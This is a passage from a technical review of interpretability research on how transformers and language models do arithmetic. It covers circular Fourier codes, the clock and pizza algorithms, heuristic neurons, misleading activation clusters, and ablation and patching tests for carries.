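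The causal evidence comes from transfer. A small model trained only on addition stayed at about 15% accuracy, while a model that started with addition and multiplication and gradually moved to addition alone reached more than 95%. In another experiment, models trained on maximum and median before moving to addition could learn it even when they were about seven times smaller than usual. These models forgot the earlier tasks but kept the structured embeddings.

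This shows that the earlier training helps, but not that the embeddings are the reason, because training also changes the attention and MLP weights. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that starting from a transformer trained on modular multiplication sped up the learning of modular addition, but models given only the embeddings from a model trained on the other operation failed to generalise. Models with fixed random embeddings did learn elementary arithmetic, so later layers can learn it without any structure in the embeddings. For the ListOps models, copying only the embeddings into a new small model would show how much of the benefit comes from them.

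### A circle that remainder groups miss

A model could also add with a circular code that the separation score does not detect. Suppose a model places the numbers 0 to 42 evenly around a circle, with number t at an angle of 360° × kt / 43. The whole number k is the frequency. At frequency 1 the numbers go round in order, so odd and even numbers alternate and the centres of the two groups almost coincide. The distance between them, in radii, is

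0.0465 / cos(180° × k / 43)

which is 0.047 at frequency 1. The typical distance of a number from its own group's centre is almost exactly 1, so the separation score is only about 0.05, even though the angle identifies every number.

There are 21 different frequencies, because k and 43 − k give mirror images of the same circle.

| Frequency | 1 | 10 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
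| Distance between odd and even centres | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 1.27 |

Splitting the 43 numbers at random into groups of 22 and 21 would typically put the centres about 0.31 apart, so for 19 of the 21 frequencies the centres of the odd and even numbers are closer together than those of typical random groups. Frequency 21 is an exception because 2 × 21 = 42, which is −1 modulo 43. Counting up in twos therefore moves one place round the circle at a time, so the even and odd numbers fill opposite halves. Remainders after division by 3 separate in the same way at frequency 14.

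With a modulus of 42, the centres of the odd and even numbers coincide exactly at every frequency except 21. At frequency 21, the numbers fall on only two points of the circle, one for even numbers and one for odd. At frequency 14, they fall on three points, one for each remainder after division by 3. Some frequencies group numbers into clusters like this whenever the modulus isn't prime, but none do with a prime modulus such as 43, where each frequency gives 43 separate points.

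The lack of clusters modulo 43 is thus weak evidence that the addition models had no structure. It counts against a few frequencies, such as 21 and 14, but does not rule out most others. The weak clusters modulo 42 and 45 are also compatible with circles at other frequencies. The score does not show that the models used circles, but a Fourier transform of each model's embeddings could show whether they did, by measuring how much of the embeddings' variation belongs to each frequency.

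For multiplication modulo 43, the labels may be wrong. Every number from 1 to 42 is a power of 3 modulo 43, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 28 modulo 43. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that transformers trained on multiplication modulo a prime work with these exponents, known as discrete logarithms. Earlier analyses, including *Towards Empirical Interpretation*, had found that such models use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes this to analysing the numbers in their usual order. When the numbers are sorted by exponent, the embeddings have only a few frequencies and the neurons form clean groups. If the ListOps models also use exponents, the labels to try modulo 43 are the remainders of the exponents after division by 2, 3 or 7, the prime factors of 42.

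### Modular addition with several circles

Transformers can learn to add by rotating around circles. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, which it quickly memorised. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%, which memorisation can't explain.

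The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each frequency k, let w = 2πk / 113. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), its position on the circle.
2. The attention heads and MLP neurons multiply and combine these values to get the position of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and the matching rule for the sine.
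3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct, and add the results for all five frequencies.

With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would score cos(2π / 113) = 0.998, almost as high as the right one. But the closest wrong answer differs between frequencies, so the right answer stands out more clearly in the total.

This mechanism does not need a separate cluster for each answer. The 113 answers are evenly spaced around each circle, only 0.056 radii apart, and their order can look random. On the frequency-42 circle, the neighbours of 0 are 35 and 78, because 42 × 35 = 1,470, which is 1 modulo 113. Colouring the points by the size of the answer, or by whether it is odd or even, would show little. The MLP activations also vary between input pairs with the same answer, which blurs any groups further. When Nanda and colleagues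 kept only the parts of the neurons' activations that depend on a + b, the network's loss fell by 77%, so the other variation was not helping.

The main evidence for the mechanism comes from ablation. Each of the five frequencies has a cosine and a sine direction in the MLP activations, making ten directions.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
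| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Without these directions, the network's loss is higher than 4.73, which is what it would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. When everything else is removed instead, the network does better than it did intact. These results are much stronger evidence about the network's algorithm than a circle in the embeddings, since two different algorithms can both use one.

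*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found the same kind of code in a one-layer transformer that adds four numbers modulo 31. That task is closer to ListOps, where sums have up to three numbers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found it in an image-generating model that learned modular addition from pictures of numbers.

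### Averaging over models with different frequencies

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same design and different random starting points. All four used the same algorithm, but with different frequencies.

| Network | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

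The five networks use 17 frequencies between them, and only 31, 42 and 52 occur twice. *Context Staircase* (2026) trained networks from ten random seeds and likewise found that the main frequency in the embeddings varied, for both addition and modular addition.

These networks are a useful positive control for the ListOps analysis because ablation has shown that they use circles to add. The centres of the odd and even numbers are at most about 0.18 radii apart on every circle, and a random split would put them about 0.19 radii apart. A score for how well odd and even numbers separate would therefore miss the structure in all five.

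Averaging would make that structure even harder to see. If a model has a single circle at frequency k, the cosine similarity between numbers s and t is cos(2πk(s − t) / n). This depends only on how far apart the numbers are, not on how the circle is rotated or how many dimensions the model has, which is an advantage of averaging similarities instead of embeddings. But circles with different frequencies do not reinforce each other. If the frequencies within each of the five networks had equal weight, the averaged similarity would be a mixture of 17 waves, each with a weight of at most 10%, compared with 20 to 33% in a single network.

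In the extreme case, models with a modulus of 43 would use all 21 frequencies equally often. The averaged similarity would be −0.024 for every pair of different numbers, and principal component analysis would show no pattern. A single model can show the same lack of pattern. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which one-layer MLP networks used every available frequency, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

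Odd–even grouping and numerical order, by contrast, have the same form in every model, so averaging preserves them. Training on multiplication and maximum encourages these properties. Some of the contrast between the structured plots for joint training and the noisy plots for addition alone may therefore reflect how much the models agree with each other, not how much structure each one has. Both et al. also show snapshots of addition-only training with no visible structure, but the loss had stalled, so the snapshots don't show what a successful model looks like.

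The researchers could check this by applying a Fourier transform to each model before averaging. With a prime modulus, they could also align the models first by renumbering each t as kt modulo n, where k is the model's main frequency. This turns each model's circle into the frequency-1 circle. Clear circles after alignment would mean that averaging had hidden the structure. If each model's variation were spread evenly over all frequencies, a memorised table would be more plausible, though a model that used every frequency equally would look the same. Holding out whole pairs of numbers would distinguish those two cases.

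### A bag of heuristics

Some models may have no carry sub-task to find. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules. They studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, with prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

Activations were first copied between prompts to find the components that affect the answer. A few attention heads bring the operands and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the middle and late layers produce the answer. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position, from layer 16 on. About 200 neurons in each of these layers (roughly 1.5%) were enough for correct answers.

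Many of those neurons respond to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even operands, to operands in a certain range or to results with a particular remainder. Nikankin and colleagues compared the prompts that activate each neuron most strongly with the prompts that fit each pattern. With a matching threshold of 0.6, they matched at least one pattern to 91% of the 3,200 selected neurons for each operation.

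Such rules can give the right answer without representing a carry. Suppose, for example, that for 347 + 285 some neurons favour answers from 628 to 637 and others favour answers ending in 2. Only 632 fits both. A model that can place the total within a range of ten and find its last digit doesn't need to represent whether the units carried, so a weak carry cluster would accurately reflect how it adds.

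Ablation supports this account. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, more than on other prompts. They attribute the partial drop to neurons that don't activate on every prompt that fits their rule, and to other rules that still support the answer. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that fit a prompt reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number from rules that didn't fit.

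The account explains the models' mistakes less well. Prompts the models got wrong had more matching neurons than prompts they got right, and those neurons' total support for the correct answer was only slightly lower.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. It found a set of neurons that matter in all three formats. Keeping only these neurons in the late MLP layers preserved most of the support for the right answer, and removing them eliminated it. Keeping or removing random sets of the same size had neither effect. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run fixed more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying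 the activations of random neurons fixed almost none.

However, the shared neurons' roles often varied between formats. For addition, only 54% of these neurons had exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, and for the other operations between 20% and 25% did. The kinds of rule included ranges, remainders, digit patterns and identical operands, but not carries.

That omission does not show that carry neurons are absent, because a method that matches neurons to a list of rules can't find a rule that isn't on the list. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the categories. The choice matters, since Du and colleagues matched only about a fifth of their neurons when they used the same approach with answer digits alone.

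Adding "the units carry" to the list would be a simple test, but it would need a different threshold. About 45% of random sums carry in the units, so a neuron unrelated to carries would match on about that share of its most activating sums. The test should also cover attention and the layers before 16, which Naganna and colleagues left intact when they kept only the shared neurons. Yan's near-perfect carry probes don't show that the model computes a carry, because the probes themselves may have added the operand digits.

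The way a model receives numbers could also explain the lack of a carry step. Llama 3 takes 347 as one token, so its input doesn't separate the three digits. Nikankin and colleagues note that people do arithmetic by splitting numbers into digits, and that a model with one token per digit might give a different result. The small models of Quirke and colleagues do take one digit per token and do compute carries. But they were also trained only on arithmetic, so comparing them with Llama 3 can't separate the effect of tokens from that of training data. In the multiplication models of Satariyan and colleagues, whether the model learned to carry depended on the format alone.

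## Clear clusters that are not circuits

When activations form clear clusters by digit or carry, an analyst may conclude that the network computes that digit or carry there, even though the clusters have another cause.

### Finding groups without labels

Reading clusters directly is most useful when the analyst has not chosen any labels. The analyst picks one sum, records its activation at one stage of the network, such as the output of an attention head, and finds the sums with the closest activations at that stage. What those sums have in common suggests what the stage represents. In a transformer trained on four-digit addition, this search points to separate steps for adding a column's digits and accounting for the carry.

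A list of nearest neighbours can suggest a new label, unlike a separability score or a probe, which can only test a label chosen in advance. Suppose an analyst knows only the simple carry, which puts 4 + 5 and 1 + 2 in the same class. If the nearest neighbours of 4 + 5 are 3 + 6, 7 + 2 and 0 + 9, the network may be treating sums of 9 separately. The analyst can then test for the three-way class ST, or for the digit 9.

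Checking nearest neighbours can also reveal a signal that isn't visible in a plot of the first two principal components. In the example of a digit circle with a small carry axis, 1,000 sums would include 50 with each combination of digit and carry. The 49 nearest neighbours of any sum would share both its digit and its carry, and the next 50 would share only its digit.

Some shared properties are coincidences. About half of random sums have a carry into a given column, so ten unrelated neighbours would all match the chosen sum's carry about once in 1,000 tries. An analyst who checks 20 such properties at 200 sites should expect about four perfect matches by chance. As with neurons picked by their scores, the remedy is to test the suggested property on new sums.

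### Inherited clusters and echoes

Clusters that survive this test may still come straight from the input. Suppose an attention head copies one operand digit to the equals sign and does nothing else. Its output forms ten clusters, and these will look sorted by carry, because a 0 never produces a carry while a 9 does so with nine of its ten possible partners. The copied digit alone predicts the carry correctly 75% of the time. The analyst can test for copying by checking whether the head's outputs still separate by carry among sums that share that digit.

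In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) give an example from outside arithmetic. They trained small networks to report several properties of an input, one of which was just the value of a single input unit. Before the networks were trained, a linear readout could recover that value from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy.

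Near the output, clusters may only reflect the answer, since any accurate model has to separate the answer digits there. In transformers that answered questions about sentences, Lampinen and colleagues found that properties with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, explained more of the variance just before the output than properties with two, such as singular or plural. They think this is reasonable because each possible value has its own output score. When two numbers are added, an answer digit has ten possible values and a carry has two, so clusters by digit would probably dominate the last layers however the model adds.

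Mistakes can help identify an echo. If a model writes 622 for 347 + 285, an echo would group that sum with others whose tens digit is 2, rather than the correct 3. The final-layer probes of Wen and colleagues fit this pattern, since they read the digit the model wrote more accurately than the correct one.

### Clock and Pizza

A plot may show geometry that a network uses without showing how the network uses it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Model A gave every position the same fixed attention weight, while Model B had ordinary attention. Both models learned embeddings that place the numbers on circles, so their embedding plots look alike, but the researchers argue that the models use those circles differently.

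On a 12-hour clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. To add 10 and 3, the Clock algorithm, which is the Fourier method that Nanda and colleagues found, multiplies their coordinates in a way that adds their angles. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, so 1 scores highest.

The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but takes a different route:

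1. It places both numbers on the circle.
2. It averages the two points. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is inside the circle, at an angle of 15 degrees and 0.26 radii from the centre.
3. It doubles the midpoint's angle to 30 degrees.
4. It scores each possible answer against that angle, so 1 wins again.

Doubling the angle is necessary because pairs with the same answer can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is at 15 degrees, but that of 6 and 7, whose sum is also 1 on a clock face, is at 195. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees. A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which ReLU neurons easily compute, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

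For a circle of frequency k, let w = 2πk / 59. The score for a possible answer c is then

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Opposite numbers all have the centre as their midpoint, so it can't be used to distinguish their sums. On the clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the same as that of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Modulo 59 there are no exact opposites, but the factor can fall to 0.027. Several circles with different frequencies help, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

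The Clock and Pizza algorithms would also give very different cluster scores just after combining the two numbers. An ideal Clock puts all pairs with the same answer on one point, while an ideal Pizza spreads them along a line through the centre, with their average position at the centre for every answer. A score based on the distance between these averages would be 0 for Pizza, even though the answer can be read from the line's direction.

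Some of the circles in Model A's embeddings hardly matter. Each of its three main circles has a companion with twice the frequency, which places numbers that are nearly opposite on the main circle close together. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the companions formed early in training to compensate for the weakness of the main circles. They are still visible in the trained embeddings, but using them alone gives an accuracy of 16.7%.

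### Telling the two algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the models by measuring how their output scores respond to the inputs. Their gradient symmetricity measure compares the effects of making the same small change to the embedding of a and to the embedding of b. The Pizza algorithm first adds the two embeddings, so the effects are the same, whereas the Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

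Distance irrelevance measures whether the score of the correct answer depends on a − b. It is the average standard deviation of that score among pairs with the same difference, divided by its standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means a − b explains most of the variation, as the Pizza formula predicts.

| Measurement | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| How circular the embeddings are | about 99.8% | about 99.8% |
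| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the first six principal components of the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

The researchers also reduced Model A's embeddings to one circle at a time and compared its output scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance for each of the three main circles, and the Clock formula about 75%. By calculation, the Clock formula would explain about 80% even in a model that followed the Pizza formula perfectly, so an analyst who knew only the Clock might have mistaken 75% for decent support.

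Further experiments varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept. As this amount increased, the networks changed fairly sharply from mostly Pizza-like to mostly Clock-like. Many networks used neither method in its circular form. Among transformers that reached 100% accuracy, only about 34% of one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of deeper ones had circular embeddings by the paper's criterion.

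### Are they really different?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both designs learn the same algorithm. They downloaded one of the original trained models of each design, grouped its MLP neurons by frequency, and applied principal component analysis to each group's values before the non-linearity, over all 3,481 input pairs. In both models, the first two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as they do under the Pizza algorithm, whereas the Clock algorithm would have put them on a circle.

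Their explanation starts from a model of a single neuron, whose value before the non-linearity is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

Here φ and ψ are shifts that the neuron learns for the two inputs. If every neuron in a group has φ = ψ, the group's activations form a disc, which takes two dimensions. If φ and ψ vary independently, the activations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which takes four. Neither case gives the Clock's circle. A network that receives the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, learned a torus.

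To see whether this was typical, the researchers trained 703 networks of each design and found the input pair that activated each neuron most. When the two shifts are equal, that pair has a = b. The peaks were concentrated around such pairs for both kinds of attention. The distance between their two distributions was small but statistically significant. It was 0.0237 on a measure that is 0 for identical distributions, compared with 0.0968 between the fixed-attention transformers and networks that simply add the embeddings.

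This is good evidence that the MLP in the Clock model does not receive a ready-made angle sum, but it does not explain away the earlier measurements of gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Those depend on the whole path to the output, where the two original models differ a great deal, while the disc describes values partway through the network. A component with less than 1% of the variance could also matter.

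*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* gives some causal evidence on that last point. It replaced first-layer neurons with fitted waves of the simple form above, and neurons in later layers with somewhat more complex ones. The networks remained accurate in most training conditions, for both kinds of attention.

That paper describes the common algorithm at a more abstract level. The Chinese remainder theorem implies that the remainders after division by 7 and 13 identify any whole number below 91. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. The paper argues that networks use an approximate version of this, in which each frequency narrows the answer to numbers close together on its circle. It also says that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could implement this algorithm. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends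 partly on how detailed the description is.

### Simple, common and early features

The label that produces the clearest clusters in a plot can also be one that isn't the most important to the model. In their main experiment, Lampinen and colleagues gave a four-layer network 32 binary inputs and trained it to compute two properties. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and each had its own output, so they mattered equally to the task.

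In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations, while the hard one explained around 5%. For properties with two equally common values, the centres of the two hard groups are therefore only about a third as far apart as those of the two easy groups. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clean clusters for the easy property and no sign of the hard one. When the researchers kept only the top components, the network's accuracy on the hard property stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

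The network still used both properties. Moving the activations along either property's direction could reverse the network's answer for that property on every test input, without changing its answer for the other. The hard property needed smaller moves, as expected if its groups are closer together.

Difficulty was only one of the causes:

- **Learning order:** Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it.
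- **Ways to compute it:** There are several ways to build a non-linear property from intermediate steps, which spreads its variance over more directions. When the researchers counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs and also trained on the hard property first, the gap disappeared.
- **Frequency:** A property that was present in 10% of the training data explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the network learned both perfectly.
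- **Output position:** In transformers that reported several properties in sequence, those reported earlier generally explained more variance.

These effects could oppose each other in an arithmetic model. A carry is easier to compute than a local sum digit, but answer digits have more possible values, which favours them near the output. Cascades are rare, so they could account for little of the variance in a model's activations even if the model handles them well. In a model that writes the leading digit first, the leading digits might form clearer groups simply because they come first.

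There is no standard correction for these biases. Some image networks favoured shape over colour, although colour was easier to learn. In the small networks, one combination of training settings slightly favoured the hard property. Changing the plotting method does not always help either. Wen and colleagues found carry groups with t-SNE, but Lampinen and colleagues found that t-SNE hid the hard property once the network had enough easy properties to learn.

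Comparisons between networks can also be misleading. In *Representation biases*, a network trained on both an easy and a hard property looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Two arithmetic models could therefore have similar activations because both represent the digits strongly, even if they handle carries differently.

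Intervening on a clear cluster can confirm that it matters, but it won't reveal anything absent from the plot. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same tools used to make such plots, such as principal component analysis and clustering. They recommend starting from a full description of the model's behaviour and looking for what the known clusters don't explain. For addition, that would mean checking whether the clusters account for long carry cascades as well as ordinary sums.

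### Clusters in untrained networks

A network can produce convincing clusters without having learned anything. Suppose an untrained transformer gives two digits equal attention and adds their random embeddings. The sums 9 + 8 and 8 + 9 then have the same activation, as if the network had learned that order doesn't matter. The next nearest neighbours of 9 + 8 are the 34 pairs that contain a 9 or an 8 but not both. Of these 35 neighbours, 29 (83%) produce a carry, compared with 45% of all pairs. Among the 35 nearest neighbours of 1 + 0, only two produce a carry. A reader of these lists could easily conclude that the network detects carries.

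The Pizza disc comes partly from Model A's trained embeddings and fixed attention. If everything after the embeddings were randomised, the attention would still add points on a circle. A random linear map could stretch or tilt the disc, but pairs with the same answer would stay on a line through the centre. The disc is therefore weak evidence that Model A's later layers have learned to add, and the step that doubles the angle is more informative.

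*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the problem on a BERT language model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through the model, averaged the activations over each sentence, and checked whether the principal components in every layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual 5% test. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests and do not expect these correlations to survive a correction. They think the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

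The paper also cites work in which more elaborate methods found apparently meaningful features, and even causal explanations, in random networks. Comparing a trained network with random ones can expose some of these errors. This comparison helps less when several incompatible explanations fit the trained network equally well, a problem the paper calls non-identifiability. The paper's categories also include a mismatch between what a study measures and what it claims. Treating a readable carry as proof that the network computes the carry would be an example.

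### Groups of neurons

A group of neurons that respond to the same inputs is not necessarily a circuit, even though neurons, unlike sums, are parts of the network. The neurons need not work together, and they may also contribute to other tasks.

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, looked for specialised MLP neurons in an image classifier and in the language model Mistral 7B. They did not study arithmetic, but their method could apply to it. They compared each neuron's average activation on one type of data with its activation on a broad reference set, and removed the most specialised neurons until accuracy on that type fell by a chosen amount. In Mistral, reaching the target fall of 20% required removing about 3.4% of the neurons on average.

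Some of the groups were fairly specific. Removing the neurons chosen for GitHub code reduced accuracy to 79% of its original level on that data and 81% on another set of code, but left it at 98 to 100% on physics, chemistry and biology texts. Other groups had misleading labels, which only the ablation revealed. Removing the neurons chosen for philosophy papers reduced accuracy to 78% on those papers and to 44% on proceedings of the European Parliament.

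The researchers repeated the selection in one randomly initialised copy of each model. Many overlaps between groups were similar to those in the trained models, although training strengthened the overlaps between some related topics and weakened others. Two kinds of data can therefore share "specialised" neurons partly because their inputs are alike. An overlap between the neurons for the units digit and those for the carry in arithmetic would need the same comparison with a randomly initialised model.

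They also grouped neurons by their input weights, without using labels. The specialised neurons were more concentrated in a few of these groups in the trained models than in the random ones, especially in the early layers and, for Mistral, the late ones. Specialisation matched the weight groups less closely in the middle layers, where studies of larger language models have found much of the arithmetic. Similarity in input weights may therefore be a poor guide to sub-tasks in those layers.

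Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes neuron groups that do have arithmetic roles. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, studied layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model represents a number on several circles, each giving the remainder after division by a different number, such as 2, 5, 10 or 100. Different groups of neurons read from and write to different circles. For 6 + 8, one group handles 0 + 0 = 0 modulo 2, another 1 + 3 = 4 modulo 5, and another 6 + 8 = 4 modulo 10.

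These groups split up addition differently from the column method. The remainders modulo 2 and 5 determine the last digit without any carrying. In 347 + 285, the remainders modulo 2 are 1 and 1, which add to 0, and those modulo 5 are 2 and 0, which add to 2. The only even digit with remainder 2 modulo 5 is 2, the last digit of 632. An analyst who coloured these neurons by digit could find clear patterns and mistake two smaller calculations for a single calculation.

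The groups also fit more than one account of how the model adds. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to particular remainders, and treated them as separate rules in a bag of heuristics. Goodfire treats such neurons as parts of an organised addition module. The main evidence for a general module is that individual neurons fire in very similar patterns across tasks, including questions about days and months. When asked for the month six months after August, the model appears to convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

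The similar firing patterns in the neuron groups are only correlational evidence, so Goodfire also changed the module's output. While the model answered "What month is sixteen months after August?", the researchers moved the activations along all the circles at once to represent a different sum, and the predicted month changed to match. Later layers can therefore use the sum represented on these circles to produce a month.

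The test is weaker evidence that the model normally works this way. The researchers made the circles many times larger than they naturally are, and a signal that strong could override other routes that usually contribute to the answer. They call their account "compelling, but incomplete". The test also moved all the circles together, so it does not show that each group of neurons does its own modular sum. A more specific test would change only the neurons for one remainder, at their natural strength, and check whether the other remainders stay the same.

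## Testing a cluster by ablation and patching

Suppose the activations at one place in a network form clusters according to whether the tens column receives a carry. An analyst can test whether the network uses that carry by changing the activation and checking the answer. Almost any large change will cause mistakes, so the analyst must first predict which mistake a changed carry would cause.

### Predicting a specific wrong digit

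In 347 + 285 = 632, the tens digits add to 12, and the carry from the units makes the tens digit of the answer 3. In 219 + 430 = 649, the tens digits add to 4 and there is no carry from the units. If the analyst copies the activation from the run on 219 + 430 into the run on 347 + 285, the new tens digit depends on what information the network uses from the copied activation.

| What the network reads from the copied activation | Tens digit it writes |
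|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| Only the carry-in | 2 |
| Only the local sum digit | 5 |
| Both of these, or the finished answer digit | 4 |

A 2 is clear evidence for a separate carry, while any other digit would suggest the copy had merely disrupted the network. But this pair can't produce a 2 if the network mixes the carry with the local sum digit at that place.

Copying from 347 + 281 = 628 avoids that problem. Its tens digits are the same and only the carry differs, so the network should write 2 whether or not the carry is mixed with the local sum digit. However, 2 is also the tens digit of the source's answer, so this matched pair can't distinguish a copied carry from a copied answer. It makes sense to run both kinds of pair.

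The whole test has five steps:

1. Calculate the digit the network should write if the value behind the cluster changed.
2. Choose an intervention that changes this value and little else.
3. Pair up sums that the network answers correctly and that differ in this value, keeping fixed whatever else determines the digit.
4. Add controls that should leave the digit alone.
5. Count how often the network writes the predicted digit, and compare the result with the controls.

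### Removing, averaging and replacing

Suppose one component's output has a value of 1.0 along some direction when a sum has no carry and 1.4 when it has one, and that half the sums have a carry. The common interventions set this value differently.

| Intervention | Value along the carry direction | Rest of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 1.2 | average over all sums |
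| Removing the direction | 0 | unchanged |
| Patching the direction | 1.0 or 1.4, from another sum | unchanged |
| Patching the whole vector | 1.0 or 1.4, from another sum | from the other sum |

If h is the activation and v is a unit vector along the direction, removing the direction gives h − (h·v)v. Patching it gives h + (s·v − h·v)v, where s is the activation from the other sum. To patch a subspace, the analyst does the same for several perpendicular directions at once.

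Zero ablation can do damage unrelated to carries. In this example, 0 is much further from both normal values than they are from each other, so later layers receive an input that no sum would produce. Mean ablation stays closer to the normal range, but the mean can also be an unnatural value. If the digits lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, where there are no digits.

The mean can also bias the model toward one answer. If 45% of sums have a carry, the average in the example is 1.18, slightly nearer to the value for no carry. Later layers might then process every sum as if it had no carry, and the model would fail only on sums with a carry. Accuracy should be reported separately for sums with and without a carry.

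Ablating a component shows whether the network needs it, but rarely what it does. For example, when Kruthoff removed the head that matters most for deciding where to carry, the network also made errors on sums without carries. Patching can give more specific evidence because it supplies a different value, so researchers can predict how the output digit should change. Baeumel and colleagues did this in their neuron swaps, predicting one answer if the neurons passed on a carry and another if they did not.

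A useful control is to copy activations from a matched sum with the same carry, which should leave the digit unchanged. Other controls are to patch the same number of random neurons, or to move the activation the same distance in a random direction. The success rate expected by chance may not be zero, because a patch that scrambled the digit at random would make the network output the predicted digit about one time in ten.

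### A carry on a ring

The four-digit multiplication models of Satariyan and colleagues show how such a test works in practice. With spaces between digits, the best of three training runs reached 89% accuracy (the others reached 80% and 78%), while a single run without spaces reached 1%. The models write the eight-digit answer directly, leading digit first. A model that writes out its working reaches 100%, but the calculation is then in its output, which leaves little to find inside the network.

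For column c, counted from 0 at the right, let S be the column sum (the total of its digit products) and γ the carry-in. The answer digit and the next carry are

d_c = (S_c + γ_c) mod 10

γ_{c+1} = (S_c + γ_c) / 10, rounded down

The layer 3 output activations at the space before the column-3 digit form a ring ordered by carry-in, from 0 to 30. If the model uses the ring, replacing an activation with one from a different carry should shift the digit by the difference between the two carries.

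Two products with the same column sum make a suitable pair. In 4195 × 2196 = 9,212,220, column 3 has a sum of 52 and a carry-in of 10, so its digit is 2. In 3456 × 2343 = 8,097,408, the sum is again 52 but the carry-in is 5, so the digit is 7. Copying the activation from the second product into the first should change the 2 to a 7.

Satariyan and colleagues ran this test on many targets with a carry-in of 10, giving each one the source with a carry-in of 5 and the closest column sum. Across the columns they tested, the sums matched exactly in 90 to 96% of cases. Their score is

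acc = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[patched digitᵢ = (Sᵢ + c) mod 10]

where N is the number of targets, Sᵢ is the target's column sum, c is the source's carry, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

For column 3, the score at the space before the digit was 0.46 after layer 2, 0.67 after layer 3 and 0.84 after layer 4, while every other position scored near zero. In layers 0 and 1, no position scored above 0.11, which random scrambling could also achieve.

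They also varied the difference between the two carries. For column 3, the digit shifted by the predicted amount in 95 to 100% of cases at every difference tested, averaged over two models. This is good evidence that the copied activation contains a graded value rather than a yes-or-no signal. A difference of 10 cannot test this, however, because it leaves the last digit unchanged.

### Matching and the last layer

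Patching results depend heavily on matching. For column 4, patching every layer at the space before the digit scored 0.85 to 0.95 with matched pairs, but only about 0.10 when the researchers copied in the average activation of all sources with the chosen carry.

The low score does not mean that the carry was missing. After the last layer, the activation at this position alone determines the digit, so copying in the same average every time makes the model write the same digit for every target. The correct prediction depends on each target's column sum, so one fixed digit will match about a tenth of the correct predictions.

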